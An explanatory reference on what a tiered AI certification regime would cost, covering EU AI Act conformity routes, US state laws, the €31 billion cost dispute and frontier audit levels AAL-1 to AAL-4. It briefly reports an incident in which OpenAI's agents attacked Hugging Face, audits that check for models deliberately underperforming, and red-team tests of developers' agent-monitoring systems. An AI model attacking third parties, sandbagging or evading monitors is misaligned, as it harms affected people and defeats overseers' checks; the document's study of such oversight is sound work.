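# What a tiered AI certification regime would cost, and who would pay

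## What is tiered AI certification, and what counts as a cost of it?

AI certification is a formal statement, by a developer or an outside body, that an AI system or the company behind it meets set requirements. In a tiered regime, the required proof becomes more demanding as the possible harm increases. A company that sells a spam filter might only have to sign a declaration. A company whose model could help someone make a biological weapon might have to admit outside inspectors or wait for a government's permission. No jurisdiction has a complete regime. The European Union and a handful of American states have passed laws creating parts of one since 2024, but most of those parts have yet to take effect. The evidence on cost is therefore mostly official forecasts, a few early prices and certification costs in other industries.

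Certification is easy to confuse with auditing and accreditation. An audit is an examination by an outside organisation, called an evaluator. A certificate may follow, but a developer can also certify its own system without an audit. In accreditation, an official body recognises an evaluator as competent and independent enough to certify others. EU member states do something close to this when they designate "notified bodies", which carry out third-party assessments under EU product law. The usual argument for outside evaluators, repeated in the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), is that they have fewer conflicts of interest than a company's own staff and notice different things. The same explainer warns that it remains very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessors want to measure. An expensive certificate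 can therefore be uninformative.

Tiers are meant to keep the cost of certification in proportion to risk. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, favoured them in *Calibrate Accountability Inputs to Risk Levels* (2024), which drew on a public consultation. One commenter had proposed a "baseline plus" scheme, in which every system meets a basic standard and riskier ones carry extra duties. NTIA also distinguished between sorting systems by the harm a particular use could do and sorting them by how capable the underlying model is. The choice affects cost a good deal, because sorting by use covers many vendors of fairly ordinary software, some of them tiny, while sorting by capability covers a few very large companies. The EU has mostly sorted by use, and the American states by capability.

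### Three tiers, and where existing rules fall

Tier 1 is self-declaration, in which the developer checks its own system or publishes its own safety plan, and is responsible for the accuracy of what it writes. Tier 2 is an independent audit. Tier 3 is continuous review by outsiders, or government approval before release. These tiers are this reference's own categories for comparing costs. No law or regulator uses them, so the last column below is a judgement about the nearest fit.

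| Rule | Who it covers | What proof it requires | From when | Nearest tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, internal control | Most stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, credit or education | The provider's own check of its quality system, documents and development process | 2 December 2027 | Tier 1 |
| EU AI Act, notified body | Biometric systems whose makers have not fully applied official standards; products whose own EU law calls for outside assessment | Examination by a notified body, then surveillance | 2 December 2027 (biometrics); 2 August 2028 (products) | Tier 2 |
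| AI Assurance Levels AAL-1, AAL-2, AAL-3 and AAL-4 | Frontier developers that agree to an audit | An audit that gives more confidence at each level | A proposal of January 2026, with no legal force | Tier 2, moving towards Tier 3 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | A published safety framework and incident reports | January 2026 | Tier 1 |
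| California SB 813 | Evaluators that seek state designation; no developer has to hire one | The evaluator's proof of competence and independence | In effect 1 January 2027; criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Accreditation for Tier 2 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | A published safety framework and incident reports within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 | Tier 1 |
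| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | A published framework, plus an annual independent audit | Start of 2027; audits from 2028 | Tier 1, then Tier 2 |

The EU AI Act bans a few practices, leaves most AI alone and puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software, credit scoring, exam marking and robot-assisted surgery as examples. Before selling such a system, the provider (the Act's word for the company that puts it on the market) has to show that it meets the requirements. Under internal control, the provider does this alone. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* says the provider verifies its quality management system, examines its technical documentation against the Act and verifies its design and development process. Under the other procedure, described in the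 European Commission's *Annex VII*, an outside assessor called a notified body examines the quality system and the documentation, then continues to monitor the quality system.

The route a provider takes depends on the kind of system. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers use internal control for nearly all stand-alone uses. Biometric systems, such as remote identification and emotion recognition, are the exception. Their providers may choose internal control only if they have fully applied "harmonised standards", the official technical standards that carry a presumption of compliance, or substitute specifications from the Commission. Those standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had by then published just one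 standard, on quality management. Unless the remaining standards or the substitute specifications arrive in time, all biometric providers will need a notified body, so the rule will work as Tier 2 even though it looks like Tier 1 with an option.

The dates in the table are recent. High-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a few days before then the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Systems already on the market are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The Omnibus also clarified that a manufacturer does not have to hire a notified body merely because its product contains high-risk AI. If the law governing the product lets the manufacturer self-assess using harmonised standards, the manufacturer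 can still do so, provided those standards also cover the AI requirements.

The Act already contains small parts of Tier 3. When a biometric system that needs outside assessment is intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public market surveillance authority assesses it instead of a notified body. The Omnibus makes the Commission responsible for the pre-market assessment of certain systems that its AI Office supervises and that need third-party assessment. Neither provision creates a licence for frontier models. General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, come under a separate chapter of the Act, which has applied since August 2025 and has no certification step.

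California's SB 53, from September 2025, is a disclosure law for developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with revenue above $500 million must disclose more detail, according to Bloomberg Government's *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Report Rules* (2025). The largest must write, follow and publish a safety framework. The law also creates a channel for reporting critical safety incidents, protects whistleblowers and sets a civil penalty that the attorney general enforces, according to the California Governor's Office (2025). It belongs in Tier 1, despite the size of the companies, because it accepts the developer's own statement as proof. New York's RAISE Act is similar, with a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

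Illinois went further in July 2026 with a law that requires annual independent audits of major frontier developers, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* adds that the law regulates evaluators' access and the retention and publication of results. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster dated the first compulsory audits to 2028 and called them the first that any state has required of large frontier developers.

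California's SB 813 creates a voluntary framework rather than a similar mandate. The legislature passed it at the end of August 2026 and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September. The final text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" and provides that no developer has to engage one or undergo an audit as a condition of operating. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, also calls the framework voluntary. Earlier drafts gave developers an incentive to seek certification by creating a presumption in court that certified developers had taken reasonable care. The enacted version treats an audit only as relevant evidence, so demand for California's designated evaluators may come mainly from customers,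 insurers and other states' laws. A companion law, AB 1405, restricts the supply of auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that the state must open a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out audits of compliance with California law.

### What to count

Suppose a firm sells software that reads shoppers' emotions from video, a high-risk biometric use in the EU, and needs a notified body. The firm's direct costs include the body's fee, the hours that engineers and lawyers spend on documentation, and the computing used for the tests. If the notified body has a six-month queue, the sales the firm loses while it waits are an indirect cost, which an estimate based on invoices will miss.

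Building the quality system is mostly a one-off cost. Surveillance is a recurring cost, and assessment can be too, because Article 43 requires a new one after any "substantial modification". Changes to a system that keeps learning after sale are exempt if the provider described them in its original documentation. For a company that ships updates every few weeks, the meaning of "substantial" could matter more than the price of a single assessment. An annual audit like the one in Illinois is easier to budget for.

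Public bodies also have costs. California's agency must draw up application rules and procedures for suspending an evaluator, convene working groups and report to the legislature, all of which requires staff before any developer hires an evaluator. Evaluators must apply for designation and file annual reports, and they will presumably recover the expense in their fees. Payments between these parties can be counted twice in a total. For example, a fee that a developer pays to a regulator is income that helps fund the regulator's budget, so adding the developer's full outlay to that full budget counts the fee twice.

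Estimates tend to differ most because they use different baselines. Total cost is everything a firm spends on the activities a rule requires. Incremental cost leaves out what it would have spent anyway. A maker of medical devices already runs a quality system, and the AI Act lets it fold the AI requirements into that system, so its incremental cost may be a small part of the total. Incremental cost also depends on what other jurisdictions already require. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the California bills because they would add a state-specific regime while national and international standards were still taking shape. However, SB 813 instructs the agency to accept, where practicable, audits that a company has bought to satisfy substantially similar requirements. If California accepts a developer's Illinois audit, complying there adds very little cost; if it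 does not, the developer may pay for most of an audit again.

Even a direct cost can be hard to value. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reported that the investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. The computing still counts as a cost, even though METR didn't pay for it. But $400,000 is the retail price, and OpenAI probably spent less to run the computation. The figure is also a poor guide to the price of a routine certificate, because it comes from a single investigation after an incident.

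### The formula for administrative cost

For staff time, governments commonly use a method called the Standard Cost Model, which comes down to one multiplication:

**Administrative cost per year = hours per task × hourly rate × number of firms × times per year**

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 firms must each make a Tier 1 declaration once a year, and that each declaration takes 40 hours of work at €60 an hour. The annual cost is 40 × 60 × 500 = €1.2 million, or €2,400 per firm. If the firms would have spent 25 of those 40 hours writing the same documents anyway, the incremental cost is 15 × 60 × 500 = €450,000 a year. Both calculations are correct, so an industry group could quote the first figure and a ministry the second.

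Frequency affects the total just as much. If every firm changes its product substantially twice a year and has to start again each time, each makes three declarations and the total rises to €3.6 million. Errors also multiply, so a forecaster who guesses half the true hours and half the true number of firms estimates a quarter of the true cost. Outside fees have to be calculated separately (price × firms × times per year), and the formula leaves out indirect costs.

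The hours are probably the least certain input for AI, because they depend on whether firms have been told what compliance requires. In the preamble to the Omnibus, EU legislators acknowledged that late standards and late national arrangements had made the burden "heavier than expected", and cited the risk of significantly higher implementation costs as a reason for the delay.

### Who bears the cost

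All of this measures how large a cost is and who pays it first. The cost's incidence is who bears it after prices, wages and investment have adjusted, which may be someone else. For example, SB 813 lets the company being assessed pay the evaluator at market rates, but that doesn't determine who ultimately bears the cost.

Imagine several developers selling similar CV-screening software to employers, and an evaluator that charges each developer $8 a year for every licence it sells. The developers pay the whole bill. They will try to raise their prices, and how far they succeed depends on how readily each side of the market can walk away. Economists measure this with elasticities, the percentage change in the quantity supplied or demanded when the price changes by one per cent. In a competitive market, and for a small charge, the customers' share is roughly

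**supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)**

with both taken as positive numbers. If supply has an elasticity of 3 and demand an elasticity of 1, employers bear three quarters. The price of a licence rises by $6, and the developers keep $2 less on each one after paying the evaluator. Had employers been quick to go back to reading CVs by hand, with a demand elasticity of 3, the split would have been $4 each. Part of the developers' share may in turn reach their staff through lower pay, or their investors through lower returns.

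Most certification costs do not grow with each licence sold. Auditing a model costs about the same whether the developer has ten customers or ten thousand. A fixed fee gives the developer no immediate reason to change its price, because the price that was most profitable before the fee still is. The developer's owners therefore bear the fee at first. Customers begin to pay later if the fee drives some sellers out of the market or keeps new ones from entering, and the remaining firms can charge more.

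## What would the lowest tier, self-declaration, cost?

Self-declaration involves no outside evaluator, so most of its direct cost is the developer's own staff time. The most detailed estimate is a research team's 2021 forecast for the European Commission. Its figures work out to about €34,000 for a modest high-risk system, plus between €40,000 and €195,000 for the developer's internal management systems, depending on what it already has.

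### What the developer has to do

Ranking job applicants is a high-risk use of AI under the EU AI Act. *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), by ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington, lists the duties of a company that sells software for this purpose. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) breaks many of those duties down into tasks. In practice, the company must do six things.

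1. Classify the system. The high-risk label attaches to particular uses. In education, for example, it covers software that assesses students or decides who gets a place, and leaves most other school software alone. A borderline case will probably need a lawyer.
2. Test it. Staff choose a measure of accuracy and explain it in words a layperson can follow. They check the training data for gaps that could lead to discrimination, and attack the system with inputs designed to fool it.
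3. Write the technical documentation, which covers the training data, the training and testing methods, the system's known limits and the human supervision it needs.
4. Set up a quality management system. This is a set of written procedures for designing, checking and correcting products, with someone in charge of keeping to them.
5. Sign the declaration and register the system in an EU database. Renda and colleagues allowed €200 for registration, after looking at what authorities charge to register medical devices and other products.
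6. Keep everything current. The company monitors the system in use, answers questions from customers and authorities, and repeats the assessment after a substantial change.

The company repeats most of this work for every product, but it needs only one quality management system.

### The cost per system

The European Commission issued an impact assessment alongside the draft Act in April 2021. For high-risk systems outside product-safety law, the Commission proposed mainly internal checks by the provider, plus registration, which is effectively Tier 1. The cost study by Renda and colleagues, produced by the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies, supported that assessment.

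The study used the German government's version of the Standard Cost Model, which assigns a standard time to each office task, such as checking data or holding a meeting, according to its difficulty. The researchers priced an hour of work at €32, the EU average for the information and communication sector. Most experts at their workshop thought this was too low for people who build AI. The model system cost €170,000 to develop and had to meet five requirements from a Commission policy paper that preceded the draft law.

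| Requirement | Hours of work | Cost of those hours | Extra staff, services and software | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 86 | €2,763 | – | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | 37 | €1,190 | €3,200 | €4,390 |
| Information for users | 113 | €3,627 | – | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | 27 | €864 | €6,900 | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | 79 | €2,533 | €8,200 | €10,733 |
| All five | 343 | €10,977 | €18,300 | €29,277 |

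The total is less precise than it looks. Only €10,977 of it comes from standard task times. The rest comes from a few round assumptions by the study team, mainly that each system needs a fifth of a full-time employee (€12,800) and €5,000 of security testing. The study also left out legal advice and consultants, because firms differ so much in how they use them.

However, €29,277 is a total cost, and many developers would test their software for accuracy even if the law didn't require it. To estimate the incremental cost, Renda and colleagues assumed that the best-prepared sector, information technology, already did half of the required work. They ranked other sectors by how heavily they use data, and assumed that most would catch up at least part of the way over time. These assumptions cut the 2025 figure by an average of 36%, to €18,629. A downward adjustment is surely right, but its size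 is based on an assumed maximum and an index of data use, not on a survey of what AI developers do.

The researchers estimated that assembling a system's technical file would cost €4,800, based on the about 150 hours a laptop's file takes. An expert in medical devices told them that a small firm might spend €10,000 to €30,000 on documentation, but that range includes internal testing, which the €29,277 already covers. To avoid counting the testing twice, the figure of about €34,000 per system adds only the €4,800 and the registration fee to the €29,277.

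### The quality management system

The study's most quoted figure is €330,000 for a new quality management system, the top of a range that starts at €193,000. Much of that cost would not apply to self-declaration, because Renda and colleagues were pricing a procedure in which a notified body audits the company. The table separates the items a self-declaring company would need from those it would not.

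| Item, for a company with 100 employees | No quality system yet | Existing system to upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Set up or upgrade the quality system | €80,100–160,100 | €5,380 |
| Train staff | €1,600 | €1,070 |
| Set up an information security system | €30,000 | €30,000 |
| Compile evidence about the quality system | €3,200 | €3,200 |
| Document one product | €10,000–30,000 | €10,000–30,000 |
| **Subtotal for self-declaration** | **€124,900–224,900** | **€49,650–69,650** |
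| Outside audits of the two management systems | €65,100–97,650 | €65,100–97,650 |
| Notified body's review of the product file | €3,000–7,500 | €3,000–7,500 |
| **Total with outside assessment** | **€193,000–330,050** | **€117,750–174,800** |

The evidence for these numbers is thin. They come from interviews with one health software specialist at Philips, who described a 100-person firm launching a single medical device. The researchers then presented the numbers at a workshop, where six of the eleven survey respondents judged them the most realistic. The €30,000 for information security is based on the researchers' prediction about best practice, and they expected a lower cost for products that handle no personal data.

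Everything in the table except the product file is a fixed cost per company. Without outside audits, a firm starting from nothing would pay between €114,900 and €194,900 for its management systems, whether it sold one high-risk product or ten. At the top of that range, a firm with ten products would pay €19,490 per product. Multiplying €330,000 by the number of AI systems in Europe would therefore be a mistake.

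The full amount also overstates the added cost for many companies. A maker of medical devices, for example, would pay about €5,000 to extend its existing quality system to AI. For running costs, Renda and colleagues estimated that a firm new to quality management would have to employ someone full time to maintain the system, at €62,400 a year. They wrote that a firm with an existing system would be doing this anyway, but they included the cost in their totals for both kinds of firm.

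### The dispute over €31 billion

In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, published a much higher forecast. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* put the cost at €10.9 billion a year by 2025. It estimated that a small or mid-sized company with one high-risk system would pay up to €400,000.

Mueller had started from the CEPS study, whose researchers objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (CEPS, 2021) that Mueller had applied their cost per system, about 17% of development spending, to all spending on AI. The main requirements covered only high-risk systems, which the researchers took to be 10% of the total and the Commission expected to be between 5% and 15%. They added that Mueller had not deducted the cost of work that companies already did.

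Most of the gap comes from the share of AI systems assumed to be covered, as the study's own projections show. To scale the cost per system up to the whole economy, Renda and colleagues divided forecast spending on AI in the EU by €170,000 and multiplied the result by that cost. With every AI system covered, no deduction for existing practice and the faster of two market forecasts, the costs for 2021 to 2025 add up to €31.3 billion, almost exactly Mueller's total. Cutting coverage to 10% lowers that to €3.1 billion. Also deducting existing practice lowers it to €2.4 billion, and then switching to the slower market forecast lowers it to €1 billion.

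In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Mueller agreed that the argument depended mainly on what share of AI systems would count as high-risk. The Center's report had classed sectors worth about 35% of the economy as high-risk. CEPS replied that the Act regulates particular uses within a sector, not whole sectors. Even if 35% of all AI spending had gone on high-risk systems, the study's method would have given a cost of about €8.5 billion over the five years, after deducting existing practice. The total reaches €31 billion only if every chatbot and film recommender in Europe has to meet the high-risk rules, which neither the draft nor the final Act required.

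Mueller also defended the estimate by saying that it included quality management systems. Commission staff replied that most AI companies already had one, so counting it would be "misleading". The cost per system alone is enough to produce the €31 billion, so quality systems seem to matter mainly for the €400,000 figure. CEPS guessed that Mueller had reached that figure by adding the €330,000 to the study's €71,400 of yearly upkeep, which includes an annual outside audit. Without outside audits, the equivalent first-year maximum is about €287,000.

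CEPS is much more convincing about the total cost. Mueller has a point about individual companies, because a start-up with no quality system and one high-risk product could face a bill in the hundreds of thousands of euros, even for a self-declaration. Haataja and Bryson, who criticised the Commission's analysis and also commented on the Center's, looked only at costs to individual organisations and put off the question of costs to the whole economy. That was probably wise, since CEPS's 10% was an assumption and its two forecasts of European AI spending in 2025 differed by a factor of two.

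### Estimates since 2021

The CEPS study allowed about €100 for buying a technical standard. That now looks optimistic, because the purchase price is a small part of the cost of following a standard. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, says that a company can take 6 to 12 months to implement one standard, and that the European standards bodies were considering about 35. No company would need all of them, but one that had to implement even three or four would spend far more time than the study assumed.

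The Digital Omnibus delays most high-risk duties by 16 months, and how much a company saves depends on the kind of cost. A firm that would have hired a full-time compliance officer on the original date avoids 16 months of salary, or about €83,000 at the CEPS rate. The delay mostly just postpones the cost of building a quality system, though that cost may be lower once the standards are finished. A company that had already prepared for 2026 saves very little.

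The closest thing to an official US estimate for Tier 1 covers California's privacy regulations. One set of rules requires businesses to assess the risks of certain uses of personal data, including some automated decisions, and to send the state a certification and a short version of the assessment each year. These duties fall mostly on companies that use software, rather than on those that develop it. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart 2025, American Enterprise Institute) reports that economists working for the state estimated 120 hours of work in the first year, or $6,768 per business at an average of $56.40 an hour. They estimated a further 240 to 360 hours of programming, or $21,874 to $32,810, for rules that require businesses to tell people about automated decisions and let them opt out.

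As in Europe, the weakest part of the estimate was the number of businesses. The economists calculated the cost of the risk assessments for 13,082, 26,163 and 52,326 businesses, then averaged the results to get $207 million for the first year. Rinehart criticised the averaging, and also the hourly rate, since a small firm may have to hire a consultant. At $148 an hour, the same 120 hours would cost $17,760.

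The hours and hourly rates are a better guide than Rinehart's ten-year totals. Using the state's numbers, Rinehart puts the cost of the risk-assessment rule at $4 billion to $7 billion over a decade. But $207 million in the first year and at most $62 million in each of the next nine add up to at most about $765 million, even before discounting future costs.

The closest official figure for frontier developers comes from the U.S. Commerce Department, which under President Biden proposed that companies with very large models or computing clusters report to it every quarter. It estimated that the reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total, or 333 hours per company if spread over 15 companies, the most it expected to be affected. Trade associations said the estimate was far too low.

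California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require published safety frameworks and incident reports, which would take more work than a survey but may still add little cost. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which analyzed state bills up to June 2026, found that the ones that became law were modest and mirrored existing industry practice. A developer that had already published a safety framework voluntarily would mainly pay to check it against the statute and to report incidents on time.

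### Asking language models for the hours

Officials often estimate the number of hours from interviews and their own judgement. In early 2025 Rinehart instead told the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as a compliance officer at a company subject to each rule, and asked how many hours the work would take.

| Rule | Official hours | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| California risk assessments, first year | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
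| California risk assessments, each later year | 18–36 | 40–150 | 150–240 |
| California automated decisions, first year | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |
| Federal reporting rule, first year | 333 | 280 | 1,140 (Claude); 380 (Grok) |

The first-year figures don't really support Rinehart's conclusion that official estimates are systematically too low. ChatGPT's estimates for automated decisions and the federal rule are both lower than the official ones, and Claude's figure for the federal rule is four times ChatGPT's. The models agree more about later years, for which all three gave higher figures than California did for both sets of rules. It is plausible that the state underestimated upkeep, since it simply assumed that each later year would cost 15% to 30% of the first.

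The test cannot show which estimate is right, because it included no record of the hours any company had worked. Agreement between the models is also weak evidence, because they were trained on much of the same text, which probably includes many complaints about red tape. Rinehart took the idea from Park and colleagues (2024), who interviewed 1,052 people, built a simulated version of each and compared its answers with the real person's, but Rinehart's compliance officers had no real counterparts. A proper trial would compare models' estimates for a rule with the hours firms had logged complying with it. Until then, a model is more useful for listing tasks an official may have forgotten than for estimating how long they take. Rinehart claims little more for the results, calling them a "gut check".

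### Will AI do the paperwork?

All of these estimates assume that people do the work. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a working paper from the Institute for Law and AI, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) argue that AI systems will soon do a lot of it cheaply. An AI agent could run safety tests on another model, write up the results, watch for incidents, file reports and track changes in the law. Ohm (2025), in *Toward Compliance Zero*, expects the cost of compliance to fall to almost nothing. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) adds that manual methods will not keep up with systems that change so often, which is a particular problem for keeping a declaration current.

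O'Keefe and Frazier are more cautious than Ohm. AI agents cannot guard a data centre, some tests need human testers by design, and automation cannot shorten a fixed waiting period before release. The CEPS figures suggest a similar limit. If AI did all 343 hours of desk work for free, the cost per system would fall from €29,277 to €18,300. AI could also take over some of the remaining work, but €6,400 of the €18,300 pays for a data scientist to provide human oversight, and automating that would defeat its purpose.

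The paper's main proposal is an "automatability trigger", a clause that keeps a rule from taking effect until AI can handle compliance at an acceptable price. The example in the paper is a law against exporting certain models without permission. It would cover a model that cost more than $10 million to train and that makes an untrained person 50% more likely to succeed in engineering a pathogen, or halves the cost of doing so. Checking this currently takes human experts, which a large developer can afford more easily than a small one. The law would therefore start one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test existed that:

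- wrongly flags no more than 1% of harmless models and misses no more than 1% of dangerous ones;
- is available to every affected firm on fair terms, for no more than $10,000 per model;
- produces a summary that a person can review.

Most existing laws limit the burden by exempting companies below some level of revenue or training compute. A trigger would instead cap the cost for everyone the law covers. It would also give software companies reason to expect a market for compliance tools. The danger is that models could become capable of helping to make a pathogen before the automated test exists, so the law would not be in effect when people most need it. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge this, and say the case for a trigger depends on whether a legislator worries more about regulating too early or too late. They also concede that it looks difficult to measure how much a tool would reduce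 real firms' costs.

A more basic objection is that cheap paperwork may be poor evidence of safety. A developer whose engineers spend weeks documenting a system will probably discover some of its faults. If an agent produces the same file overnight, perhaps nobody at the company will read it. This matters most in Tier 1, where no outsider checks the file before the product goes on sale. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that regulators could make fewer inspections of companies that use approved tools, or presume that those companies are complying. They would withhold that benefit from a company that gave the tool misleading information, and they want regulators to be confident first that the tools make systems safer in use.

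That confidence would be hard to establish. In the paper's example, to be 95% sure that a test misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, a regulator would have to try it on about 300 models already known to be dangerous and see it catch every one. There are almost certainly far fewer than 300 such models.

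## What would independent audits and continuous review cost?

A company that gets an independent audit pays an outside evaluator on top of the cost of self-declaration. A 2021 forecast estimated the evaluator's fee at roughly €68,000 to €105,000 for a 100-person company launching one high-risk product in the EU. Frontier developers would pay far more, with estimates ranging from $300,000 for a few weeks' work on one system to several million dollars a year for continuous review. Outside evaluators worked inside several frontier companies in 2026, but METR, which did much of the published work, does not take payment for such assessments. Its record is therefore more useful for estimating how much work an assessment takes than what it would cost.

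### Audits of ordinary high-risk systems

Outside audits of a firm's management systems and a notified body's review of its product file would cost €68,000–105,000, according to the CEPS study by Renda and colleagues. That is about a third of what a firm with no quality system would spend in total. A second product would mainly add another file review, at €3,000–7,500.

After the first year, a company spends much less on the outside audit than on its own staff. The study's allowance for yearly upkeep leaves at most €9,000 for the audit after paying the employee who maintains the quality system.

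The study's figures are for a medical device, and notified bodies have assessed medical devices against established standards for years. The first AI assessments could easily cost more, since assessors will have to work out for themselves what counts as enough evidence.

Companies can also seek a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary international standard for managing AI. The nearest comparison in the CEPS study, an outside audit of one management system, is only an analogy. If the study's two audits cost about the same, each would cost a 100-person firm roughly €33,000–49,000. The certificate covers a company's procedures, so it is weak evidence of how any particular model behaves.

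### Four levels of audit for frontier developers

A frontier developer is harder to audit because it has many models, changes them often and keeps most of the relevant information secret. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit gives. At the lowest level, the auditor takes most of what the company reports on trust. At the highest, the auditor assumes that the company may be lying. AAL-1 and AAL-2 correspond roughly to Tier 2, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 to Tier 3.

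Suppose a developer states that its new model cannot give attackers serious help in breaking into a power company's computers.

An AAL-1 audit of that statement would take between a few weeks and a few months. The evaluator queries several versions of the model, with the safety filters on and off, through an API, the connection that customers' software uses. It also runs its own private tests of hacking ability, reads a limited set of internal documents and interviews a few key staff. The audit would catch a model that writes working attack code when asked in a standard way, but it would miss an ability that appears only after skilled coaxing, and any model that the company chose not to mention. Evaluators could already do this work in January 2026, although it would not qualify as an audit under the standards of some other industries.

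An AAL-2 audit takes months, and the evaluator relies mainly on evidence it has gathered itself. It repeats some of the developer's hacking tests, looks for signs that the model is deliberately underperforming, and checks that the model it tested is the one customers are using. It can remove all the safeguards, read samples of the training logs and ask staff in several departments whether they really followed the release procedure. With this access, it would have a good chance of noticing that the developer had reported only favourable results. It could still miss a secret training run or a careful fraud, because it sees only samples. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to be ready by early to mid-2026 if the industry invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets.

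Under AAL-3, a lead evaluator stays for several years, brings in specialist subcontractors, and can inspect the inner workings of every model and any decision in the company. The evaluator reviews major training runs and releases as they happen, while automated systems watch for changes in the models and track how the company uses its computing power. In the example, the evaluator could discover that staff were using a more capable internal model that nobody had tested for hacking. The certificate weakens automatically when something important changes. An elaborate deception could still succeed, for instance if the company tampered with the monitoring.

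AAL-4 is meant for auditing a company or country that will cheat if it can. Several independently selected evaluators make unannounced inspections, check tamper-evident logs, offer rewards to whistleblowers and break open samples of computer hardware to look for hidden changes. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might need audits like this to verify an agreement on AI safety. Even these audits could miss an entirely new method of evasion. In January 2026 the paper described AAL-3 as at least very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible. It guessed that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon.

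### How far to trust the price estimates

Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000–600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and AAL-3 or AAL-4 several million dollars a year. The first two figures are per audit, so a company that needed several audits a year would pay several times as much.

The single estimate covering both AAL-3 and AAL-4 is particularly doubtful. AAL-4 requires several separate teams, physical inspections and technology that does not yet exist, so it should cost much more than AAL-3.

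Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that no standard exists for a rigorous audit. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Developers publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests. An evaluator quoting a price today would therefore have to guess how much time it would spend developing methods.

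Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an annual audit from 2028, and the cost will depend heavily on how thorough the state expects the audit to be. An audit as light as AAL-1 would cost each developer up to $600,000 a year, while one as thorough as AAL-2 would cost at least $1 million.

### Labour, security and repeat work

If an experienced evaluator costs $10,000 a week including overheads (an invented figure), an AAL-1 fee of $300,000–600,000 would pay for five people for six to twelve weeks, with nothing left for computing. Five people may be too few. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs someone to match every role in the development team, since nobody can audit a role they do not understand.

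Narrower tests are much cheaper. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In October it reported a similar three-week test at OpenAI, by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Both tests found new vulnerabilities. At the assumed rate, and if everyone worked full time, the labour cost about $30,000 at Anthropic and $60,000 at OpenAI. However, each test covered one kind of safeguard, and a certificate would require the evaluator to check a whole set of requirements.

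The developer's own staff also have to take part. Chiodo argues that access to a million documents is useless unless auditors can talk to the people who wrote them. An AAL-2 evaluator would interview staff in safety, security, policy and product teams, and the hours they spend answering questions are a direct cost to the developer on top of the evaluator's fee.

Secrecy adds costs for both the developer and the evaluator. A developer may have to lend evaluators monitored laptops, give them desks on its premises, or build an environment where they can test a model without copying it and without the developer watching the tests. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software for this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Much of this setup is a one-off expense, so later audits should cost less. The evaluator also has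 to protect itself, because access to unreleased models makes it an obvious target. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes that they reached nothing sensitive.

Repeating audits may add more to the cost than any of these. Brundage and colleagues recommend reviewing slow-changing things, such as a company's governance, once or twice a year, with an extra review after a major release or serious incident. A developer with four major releases a year, and an AAL-1 audit for each, would pay $1.2–2.4 million annually, more than the starting price of an AAL-2 audit. The evaluator would presumably charge less after the first audit because it would already know how the company works.

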